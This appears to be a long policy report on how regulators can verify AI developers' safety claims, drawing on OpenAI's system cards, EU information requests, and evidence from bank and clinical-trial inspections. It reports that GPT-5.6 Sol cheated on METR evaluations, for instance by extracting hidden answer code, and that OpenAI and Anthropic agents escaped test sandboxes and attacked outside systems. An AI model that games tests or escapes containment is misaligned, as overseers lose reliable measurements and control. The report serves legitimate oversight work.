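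A second table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI writes that a High rating in any tracked category calls for a misalignment safeguards report. Taken literally, this means that a High rating alone is enough to require the report. But OpenAI lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so it could argue that the requirement applies only to models with that ability. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that the law is unclear about what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

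If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's own system card supplies much of the evidence for a breach. In it, OpenAI states that its monitoring of internal use happens after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI writes that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI also concedes that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

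A regulator would therefore need more than the public documents, including the Safety Advisory Group's record of its decision and any evidence of whether OpenAI's staff had understood the framework this way before the release. It would also need to know how widely staff were using the model, since the safeguards apply to "large-scale" internal deployment. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Within a few days of the release, outsiders had nevertheless found the relevant promise, an apparent failure to keep it and a partial admission.

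In July 2026, after an incident with rogue models, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, again compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework. They told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), that a model in internal use seemed to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's promise for that level is much clearer. It will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The difficulty was establishing what the model could do, which nobody can learn by reading the framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

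### Comparing versions

Officials compare versions of a framework to find changed thresholds, dropped commitments, and places where "will" has become "may". Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company does not publish a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a reasonable adaptation or a weakening of its commitments.

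OpenAI publishes such a log, and its explanations of version 2 would have alerted a careful reader to the later dispute. In that version, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three and made long-range autonomy a "research category", for which it had not yet decided on safeguards and milestones. Ten months later, it cited the absence of long-range autonomy to explain why it had not needed certain safeguards.

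OpenAI published its clarification in a system card, so officials who compared only successive versions of the framework would have missed it. A developer may also spread its policy over several documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, contains its own definition of loss of control, so officials need to read it alongside the Preparedness Framework.

The tests change as well. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI added new scenarios to its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that the model tries to attack, and repaired an old scenario that had an unintended weakness. The new model passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%. For comparison, OpenAI listed results for three older models on the same set. It gave one of them, GPT-5.2-thinking, a pass rate of 47%, but that figure counts as failures 4 scenarios that have only a dash in place of a result. Over the 11 scenarios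 with a result, the rate is 64%. An official estimating how fast cyber capability is growing would get a rather different answer depending on which figure they used.

The Transparency Index needs the same care. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies, and these changes may account for part of the fall. Comparing individual items gives firmer evidence. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

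### Testing whether the numbers support the conclusion

Reviewers can make some checks using only the published report. In the text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a Cyber Range scenario called Leaked Token, but the card's table shows that this model failed the scenario and GPT-5.2-Codex passed it. The reported pass rates for the two models, 60% and 53%, agree with the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. OpenAI repaired Leaked Token after finding a weakness in it during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex. That model may have passed by exploiting the weakness, but only the transcripts could confirm it.

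In other cases, the missing part of a test could change a score by more than the difference a developer reports. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks about breaking into web applications, and that its predecessor scored 87%. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the tasks. The new model's score on all 40 could have been anywhere from 76.5%, if it had failed the other 6, to 91.5%, if it had solved them. That range is five times as wide as the reported gap between the models. The omission mattered little here because OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High anyway, but it would matter if a developer used a similar score to rule out a danger.

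The published score may also differ from the one a developer uses to make its decision. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, since the model may still know the answer. Its charts do not appear to count refusals this way. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or partly declined 8.3% of the questions in one test, so the score used for the decision would be about 8 points higher than the one on the chart. Readers can make that correction only because OpenAI disclosed the refusal rate.

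The form of a test can hide progress between models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a form in which each question has one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended form, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier form may have reached a ceiling. An official who knew of the harder form could have asked why OpenAI had not used it, although SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

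Conclusions about safeguards deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI judged the remaining risk from universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, to be acceptable "primarily because discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging". According to the card, testers in one campaign found six complete ones in 1,375 hours, or one roughly every 229 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute found one in about 10 hours. The Institute's testers are unusually skilled. OpenAI also relies on monitoring, which would have many chances to detect a real attacker using the Institute's method, because that method could take up to 200 attempts per request. But an official could tell from the card alone that OpenAI's main reason looks weak against the most capable attackers.

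### One model, three scores

Real testers have faced the same question as the Northfield engineer who turned 3 successes into failures, but on a larger scale. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour, for example, its 50% time horizon is one hour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

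GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
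|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the last implies that it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the work as set. But a model that breaks out of a test by finding flaws in software has also shown a skill, which may be what testers want to measure in a test of hacking ability.

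A developer could have published only the 11.3 hours, and the figure would have been true and consistent with METR's standard method. Even the confidence interval would not have shown readers how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule, because both other estimates lie outside it. Testers calculate such an interval after choosing a scoring rule, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to choose. Officials reading a single score need to know how many attempts the testers reclassified or discarded, and what the score would have been without those changes.

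METR still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the state of the art and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This outside evaluation relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which the company had shared.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential material, and says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that METR's evaluation is not formal oversight. When a model report comes with an outside evaluation, an official should look for a similar statement of who could change that evaluation.

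### Listing what is missing

The reviewer bases any request to the developer on the list of missing items. Some gaps are already deficiencies because the law requires the item. Others matter because the developer's conclusion depends on the missing information, such as the number of attempts. The hardest gaps to list are those that leave no trace in the document, mainly unreported runs.

If Northfield reported that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 10 attempts, that would not show that the model can't do it. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 26%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, so the result is compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. After 50 failures in a row, the bound falls to 6%. For a fail on OpenAI's Cyber Range, which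 means no success in 16 trials, it is 17%.

These limits apply only if the reader has seen every attempt. If the true success rate is 10%, a single run of 10 attempts will show no successes 35% of the time. If Northfield makes three such runs, there is a 72% chance that at least one will show none, and Northfield could then report only that run. The table extends the calculation, and its last column gives the 95% limit for a reader who knows that the developer made several runs and reported only the one with the fewest successes, in this case none.

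| Runs of 10 attempts | Chance that at least one run shows no success, if the true rate is 10% | Highest true rate compatible with the reported zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 26% |
| 3 | 72% | 33% |
| 5 | 88% | 37% |

This can happen without the developer intending to deceive anyone. A team might abandon two runs because of software faults, and be more inclined to look for faults when a run has surprising successes. Either way, the published sentence is "no success in 10 attempts". A reader cannot tell whether it describes the only run or the most reassuring of three, so they don't know which row of the table applies.

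One of the *STREAM (ChemBio)* criteria is that developers state how many runs they made. If Northfield left the number out, an official would know exactly what to ask for. If it reported one run after making three, that would be a false statement, which is easier to pursue under California's law than an omission. But the official would need records of every run to show that the statement was false.

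## Requesting information and testing models remotely

Officials who have listed what a report lacks can ask the developer for it, in an informal conversation or a formal request backed by fines. They can also compare the report with outside evaluators' results, or test the model themselves over a secure connection. They can do all of this from their own offices.

### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" to assess compliance and clarify questions, according to a published FAQ described in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office held such dialogues in the year before its enforcement powers began. It says they will continue and may intensify, and that it may use its formal powers if a dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

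A dialogue can help officials work out what to ask for. In an hour's conversation, Northfield's engineers might explain that the job scheduler keeps an entry for every run and that the scoring program saves a file for every attempt. Officials could then ask for those records specifically instead of "relevant test results", which would let Northfield decide what counts as relevant.

However, the fines for incomplete or misleading answers apply to formal requests under Article 91, so Northfield would take a smaller legal risk by leaving the larger run out of a conversation than out of a formal reply.

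### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

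*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gives that figure for companies asked about copyright. Those questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The safety questions went to an unstated number of companies, including some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

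The Commission has not named the recipients. From Virkkunen's account, the safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and buildings against theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

All of these questions concern a developer's general practice. None of the published accounts mentions a request for the transcripts or scores of a particular test. A developer can answer questions about its general practice by writing new descriptions of its own conduct, so officials reading the replies would still be doing a desk review, though they would have more detail and the developer could be fined for misleading them.

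Euractiv reported that companies must answer, but that if one didn't, the Commission would send another request before imposing a fine. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December, the Commission had not published the replies or any findings from them.

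### Questions about the summer's incidents

The AI Office's follow-up was much more specific. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about such attacks. The Commission sent them more questions on 6 November, according to ECO.

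According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) gives 24 November as the date the answers arrived, which other outlets have not confirmed. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed officials or others familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

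Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Anthropic's disclosure supports this. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the company found its three incidents only when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. A request for a list of incidents turns up only those that somebody at the company has already noticed. If the AI Office had asked Anthropic for such a list in June, Anthropic could have answered honestly that it knew of none.

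The attack on Hugging Face also left evidence outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents, so officials could compare its account with OpenAI's. A test that stays inside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, leaves no such record elsewhere.

The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the companies may dispute whether it covers these requests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* acknowledged that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but said they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters less for Northfield's hacking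 test, because Northfield released the model and relied on the test to justify the release. It could matter a great deal for records about a model that a developer tested but never released.

### Checking whether a list is complete

Officials can check a developer's list against runs or incidents they already know about. Suppose an outside evaluator and a former employee have told them about 5 of Northfield's test runs. If Northfield's list omits one of those runs, officials have found a specific gap and have reason to doubt the rest of the list.

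If all 5 are on the list, that is only weak evidence that the list is complete. A list that omitted 45% of all runs would still contain all 5 about one time in twenty, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is roughly 5%. If 50 known runs were all on the list, the same calculation would give an omitted share of about 6%. Both figures assume that the known runs are a random sample, which they rarely will be. Developers are least likely to leave off runs that outsiders have heard about, so the true omitted share could be larger.

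For this reason, officials benefit from withholding what they know until the developer has answered. The Commission could withhold its knowledge of incidents it learned about from third parties, but not of those already reported in newspapers.

### The FDA's remote assessments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience of demanding records remotely. In 2012 Congress added section 704(a)(4) to the main federal law on food and drugs, which lets the agency require a drug manufacturer to send any records that inspectors could have examined at the plant, "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection". Congress specified that this power does not replace inspections, and in 2022 extended it to medical device makers and sites involved in clinical research.

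The scope of an FDA records request depends on what an inspector could see in person, and a drug company that holds back a record knows that an inspector may later come and find it. The AI Office has no inspection power over models, so its requests under Article 91 of the EU AI Act instead cover the information needed to assess compliance.

The FDA used this power more during the pandemic. In March 2020 it postponed most inspections because of the risks of travel and infection, but it still had to decide on new drugs and supervise existing factories. It requested more records, tested more product samples and relied on inspections by trusted foreign regulators. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these substitutes in early 2021. The FDA had judged inspections by certain European regulators equivalent to its own, but it considered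 records requests and sampling useful without being equivalent.

The requests did reveal violations. In several warning letters to makers of non-prescription products, the FDA relied on the company's records to show that it had not tested ingredients such as glycerin for a poisonous contaminant, or had not properly tested finished batches before sale. Missing tests are relatively easy to detect remotely because a company that never ran a test has no result to send. But if a company repeated a test until it passed and sent only the last result, the file could look complete. FDA inspectors have found such cases by searching the laboratory's computers.

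Counting the violations the FDA found remotely would not show how many it missed. To measure that, the agency would have to inspect a sample of the same plants afterwards and compare the findings. GAO recommended in 2021 that the FDA fully assess its alternative tools, including whether they could provide the information it needed when inspections were impossible. The pandemic experience is good evidence that records requests can find serious deficiencies, but an AI regulator could not use it to estimate how likely they are to do so.

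In final guidance from June 2025, the FDA uses the term "remote regulatory assessment" for an examination of a company or its records that officials carry out entirely off-site. Some assessments are mandatory, including records requests under section 704(a)(4). Others need the company's consent and can include live video of the premises and screen sharing. The FDA doesn't treat any of them as an inspection in the legal sense. Officials don't issue the formal notice that opens an inspection or the standard form listing an inspector's observations at the end, though they may give the company a written list of problems.

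Company staff control more of the search when an official works remotely than when an inspector visits. On a video tour, the official sees a room only if the employee holding the camera walks into it. In a records request, the official names the records, but the company's staff find them. An inspector at the plant can open a cupboard because it looks odd.

### Comparing results with outside evaluators

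An outside evaluator may have tested the same model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The paper comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on discussions with 39 experts.

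If an evaluator's score is much higher than Northfield's, officials have reason to ask further questions, but not yet to make a finding. The evaluator may have tested a later version of the model, given it better tools, or allowed more attempts at each task. Officials have to match these settings before they can attribute the difference to misreporting. Even if both scores are accurate, a large difference may show that Northfield's elicitation was weak.

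Agreement between two scores can also mislead. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores from OpenAI, so it was not a fully independent check of them. An evaluator may also have had access only to the version of a model that refuses some requests. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, which is why the AI Office asked developers in August about evaluators' access.

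### Levels of access to a model

Officials can also test models themselves. How much the tests reveal depends on the officials' access, which Hurel and colleagues divide into three levels, using an earlier classification. Their project, which Google supported, covered private evaluators and independent researchers rather than regulators, but the technical needs are much the same.

| Level | What the tester receives | A possible use in the Northfield case |
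|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Run the 40 tasks on the version that customers use |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, the ability to train the model further, and fuller documents, including test results | Train the model not to refuse, run the tasks again and compare the scores |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to weights, internal activity and training data, with internal findings from tests | Look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

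Hurel and colleagues report the argument that outsiders at AL1, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, may misidentify why it behaved as it did. More access removes some of this uncertainty but increases security risks.

Their two higher levels also include documents about past tests, which the AI Office would have to request separately under Article 91.

A regulator needs a connection that can handle many long attempts, because one rerun of the 40 hacking tasks would reveal little about the model's true success rate. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has a 15% chance of success, in line with Northfield's report. The model would still solve 8 or more tasks in 24% of reruns, which is enough to reach the 20% threshold. If the true chance were 22.5%, the rate that the scoring program first recorded, the model would solve 6 or fewer in 17% of reruns. Ten reruns, or 400 attempts,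 would yield about 60 successes at the lower rate and 90 at the higher one. Officials who drew the line at 75 successes would choose the wrong rate only about 3% of the time.

The reruns would also give officials their own transcripts. If the model again exploited the flaw in the test environment, they could see what it did and decide for themselves whether that counts as success.

### Keeping remote tests secure

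Hurel and colleagues name seven security risks of outside access: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They propose a combination of technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The underlying principles include giving each person the least access the task requires, limiting how long that access lasts, and planning on the assumption that someone will break in.

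For a test of Northfield's model, this could mean a login that works only for named officials, opens only the version under test and expires when the test ends. Officials who need to change the model's internal state could work on a copy inside Northfield's computing environment, so that the weights never leave it. But Northfield would then control the machines, so officials would have to trust it to obey any order not to log their tests.

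A regulator can avoid that dependence by running tests in its own environment. The German trade publication etailment reported that in September 2026 the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It gave no details, and it is unclear whether developers would transfer model weights to these environments or keep the models on their own servers and connect them remotely. If developers transferred the weights, the regulator would control the test but also become a target for anyone who wanted to steal the model. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about test results and computing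 use, because the strictest duties still depend on self-declaration.

The test environment must also keep the model from escaping. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied code packages to the sandbox. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models reached the real internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests. Having an outside tester therefore did not prevent an escape, and a Commission team running hacking tests would face the same danger. The RUSI list of risks, published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, has no separate category for a model that escapes its test environment.

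### What the developer still controls

Officials working remotely can usually determine whether a report contains what the law requires, because they can ask for a missing explanation and record whether it arrives. They can also get strong evidence about whether a reported score is true. Northfield would send the 3 disputed transcripts and the original scores, and officials would compare them with one another and with their own reruns.

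But Northfield would be sending copies, and officials could not easily tell whether anyone had edited them. They could ask for records of the same event from two separate systems, such as the scoring file and the log of computing time, since someone who altered one might forget to alter the other. Officials testing a model remotely also cannot tell from its answers which version they are testing. Northfield could give each version's weights a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the weights change, but to check it officials would need access to the weights or to trusted software running alongside them.

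Remote checks are weakest at finding what a report leaves out. Rerunning the test with the larger budget would not show officials that Northfield had already run it with that budget. They would need the record of the earlier run, and Northfield chooses what to include in its reply.

Screen sharing like the FDA's would narrow that choice. An official could watch by video as an employee opened the job scheduler, then ask to see every job the testing team ran in the month before release. Article 91 gives no express right to such a session, though Northfield might agree to one in a compliance dialogue. Even then, the official would see only the scheduler the employee opened, and might never learn that the team also rented computing time elsewhere.

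## Deciding whether a visit will add anything

A visit is worthwhile if it is likely to reveal something that documents and remote tests would miss, or to change how the company behaves. Researchers have studied these effects in banks, clinical trials and workplaces. Nobody appears to have measured them for AI developers, so an AI regulator must judge how closely its own situation resembles those settings.

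### Predicting which banks will fail

American bank examiners visit a bank, look through its loans and controls, and rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). In the 1980s this was called the CAMEL rating, after capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. Between visits, supervisors rely on the accounting reports that every bank files each quarter. Cole and Gunther (1995) tested whether the ratings or the reports better predicted bank failures in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*.

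They studied 9,880 banks that had a rating at the end of 1987. Of these, 244 failed in the two years from April 1988. For the off-site forecast, they estimated how seven figures from the quarterly reports, such as capital and overdue loans, had been related to earlier failures. They then applied that model to the reports for the end of 1987. They ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth.

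| Banks included | Number of banks | Failures in the worst tenth by examination rating | Failures in the worst tenth by off-site model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated on data from the last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Rated on data from the last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Rated on data from the last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Rated on data from any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
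| All banks, however old the rating | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings did about as well as the model, but the ratings were much less accurate overall when older ones were included. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, also found that a rating becomes noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign it.

The model benefited from on-site visits, so these results favour desk review less than they seem to. Examiners make banks recognise losses they have not accounted for, and those losses then appear in the quarterly reports. Cole and Gunther argue that this improved the model's forecasts. These corrections can't fully explain the model's accuracy, because it also did very well where examiners had made none recently. Among the 2,008 banks with the oldest ratings, based on data from 1986 or earlier, the tenth that the model ranked worst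 included 95% of the failures, against 59% for the tenth with the worst ratings. Those failures may, however, have been unusually easy to predict.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the examiners, who did not design their ratings to predict failure. Estimating a model like this typically requires data on 50 to 100 failures. Only 11 American banks failed in 1994, too few to estimate a new model.

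### Correcting a company's own figures

Predicting whether a bank will fail is different from checking whether its accounts are true. A bank that expects some of its loans to go bad must set money aside (a provision), which reduces its reported profit. A struggling bank has a reason to set aside too little, because higher reported profit makes its capital look stronger and may help it avoid restrictions.

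Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, looked for such cases in 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998. They compared the figures that banks first reported with the figures on file in May 2000, after any corrections. Banks later raised their provisions in 2.69% of cases where examiners began a visit in the quarter after the report, and in 0.72% of cases where no examination took place in the following year. They lowered their provisions in 0.31% and 0.17% of cases, respectively.

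Examiners tend to visit weak banks sooner, and weak banks may correct their accounts more often anyway. To account for this, Gunther and Moore used the examination timetable. Banks were due for a visit at least every 12 or 18 months, so a visit might fall early in the year for reasons unrelated to the latest accounts. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward correction by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year.

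That is a small increase in probability, but the corrections were large. Banks that raised their provisions after an examination added an average of more than 0.6% of their assets, at a time when most banks earned about 1.2% of their assets in a year. The study probably understates what examiners found, because a bank can also put a newly discovered loss into its next report instead of correcting the old one. The study also covered good years for banks, when they had few losses to hide.

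Desk information can help supervisors choose where to inspect. *Financial Statements and Reality* (Gunther and Moore, 2000), an earlier article on the same data, looked only at banks that examiners had last rated satisfactory and sorted them by their share of overdue and other problem loans. In the worst tenth, 9.6% of banks with an examination in the first quarter raised their provisions, compared with 1.5% of those with no examination that year. In the best tenth, the figures were 0.8% and zero. The sorting used corrected figures, so the pattern may look somewhat sharper than it would have to a supervisor at the time.

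The same article reports that, of the banks examiners visited in the first quarter, 36% of those downgraded to problem status raised their provisions, compared with 1.4% of those not downgraded. The same discovery can lead to both the downgrade and the higher provisions. The 36% therefore describes banks where examiners had already found something, and doesn't show how likely a visit to an ordinary bank is to find anything.

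The Bank of Italy's surprise inspections allow a cleaner comparison, because a computer program chooses the banks almost at random from a list of eligible ones. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) compares small mutual banks that inspectors visited with eligible ones that they didn't. Both groups had to send the supervisor monthly reports on their balance sheets and lending, so the difference between them shows what a visit added to regular desk supervision.

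Inspected banks increased the stock of loans they classed as bad by about 3.6%, and their provisions by 3.8%. Both increases came within the first quarter after the inspection, so a slow decline in the loans is unlikely to have caused them. Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that banks tend to misreport losses unless someone inspects them. However, inspectors can order a bank to reclassify a loan, so the increase partly reflects their judgement about borrowers who might yet have repaid.

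### Changing what a company does

Inspections also made board members of the Italian banks more likely to leave and led the banks to hire more staff for their control units. Total lending fell by about 2.3% and recovered within seven quarters, but the banks cut only their lending to failing firms and moved new credit towards healthier ones. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim and colleagues, 2023) covers two waves of inspections in Portugal, in 2012 and 2013, that largely surprised the banks. These inspections also reduced lending to firms that the banks were keeping alive to avoid admitting a loss.

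*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of visits against desk reviews. The researchers followed 81 large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. Supervisors concerned about loans on offices and shops inspected 22 of the banks on site for up to three months each, put another 15 through a detailed desk review, and did neither at the other 44. The researchers measured each bank's coverage ratio, the money it has set aside for losses on commercial property as a percentage of its bad property loans.

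After an on-site inspection, the ratio rose by 12 to 14.5 percentage points on average, relative to the 44 other banks, and most of the increase lasted for about nine quarters. After a desk review, the ratio was about 12 points higher by the second quarter, but the effect then disappeared. The average effect of desk reviews over the whole period was between 0.4 and 3.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

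This contrast is uncertain. In the analysis with the most controls, the average effect was 12.1 points for inspections (standard error 4.5) and 3.5 points for desk reviews (standard error 7.1). Assuming the two estimates are independent, the gap is 8.6 points with a standard error of about 8.4, so chance could easily have produced it. Supervisors also chose the banks by risk instead of at random. The study is good evidence that inspections were followed by lasting change, but weaker evidence that desk reviews achieved less.

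It also can't separate the effect of the visit from the effect of the corrective measures that followed. Inspectors imposed an average of 13.5 measures per bank, 60% of them of high or very high severity, while desk reviewers imposed an average of 5.1, 28% of them that severe. Desk reviews might have had a more lasting effect if they had led to equally demanding measures.

California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed researchers to test whether visits change conduct. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims, so the result didn't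 depend on what inspectors recorded. However, the study compared inspection with no inspection, and a demand for safety records might have achieved some of the same reduction.

Changes in conduct can also be short-lived. *Stressed Banks?* examines a large review of banks' assets by the European Central Bank. After the review was announced, the banks under review sold some of their riskier securities, and they bought such securities again when it was over, but they did not go back to riskier lending.

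### Clinical trials and remote monitoring

The organisers of a clinical trial have to check that the hospitals and clinics taking part follow its rules. Traditionally, they send monitors to compare the reported data with patients' files. In central monitoring, staff at a coordinating centre instead look for errors and odd patterns in the data each site sends in.

*Challenges, successes and patterns of enrolment* reports that START, a trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment, recruited 4,688 participants. In an experiment on monitoring, the trial's organisers randomly assigned 99 sites to a yearly visit and 97 to none. All the sites had central monitoring and made regular checks of their own. The organisers counted serious problems, such as faulty consent, patients who should not have been admitted, and illnesses reported more than six months late.

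The organisers recorded such a problem for 6.4% of patients at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. They found no fraud. The visits cost more than $2 million, and the organisers judged that they were of limited value to the trial.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how likely the checks are to detect a problem. If problems were equally common in both groups and the visits found them all, the central and local checks alone caught 3.8 out of every 6.4, or 59%. The true share is probably lower, because visits may have missed some problems and may have prevented others, in which case the unvisited sites had more problems than the count suggests.

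How useful visits look also depends on whether one counts sites or patients. At least one serious problem was found at 57% of the visited sites and 35% of the others, so visits look more useful for identifying which sites have a problem than for estimating how many patients it affects.

TEMPER, a study of three cancer trials, tested whether central data could be used to choose which sites to visit. Researchers paired 42 sites that the central data had flagged with 42 similar sites that it had not, and monitors visited them all. They found at least one major problem that central staff had missed at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out problems with renewing patients' consent, the figures were 86% and 60%. The flags were therefore of some use, but most of the unflagged sites had major problems too.

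More visits are not necessarily better. In ADAMON, researchers randomly assigned sites in 11 clinical trials to intensive visiting or to a lighter programme that still included some visits but focused on each trial's main risks. Independent auditors later found serious problems about as often in both groups. In a 2021 Cochrane review of monitoring strategies, Klatte and colleagues found only eight eligible studies and considered the evidence too limited for reliable conclusions.

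### Why the results differ

One reason is that banks gain from misreporting losses, while a clinic gains little from losing a consent form. In Gunther and Moore's data, upward corrections after an early examination outnumbered downward ones by almost nine to one. Innocent mistakes would normally be more evenly split, although examiners also look harder for hidden losses than for excessive caution. Upward corrections were 3.7 times as common with an early examination as with none, whereas recorded problems in START were 1.7 times as common with visits as without them. The two ratios measure different things, and the banks that examiners visited first were somewhat weaker, so the comparison is only suggestive.

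A visit can also add something when nobody has a motive to mislead. The sites in TEMPER had no obvious reason to hide most of what the monitors found. Often nobody there had noticed it, so a remote reviewer would have had no record to ask for.
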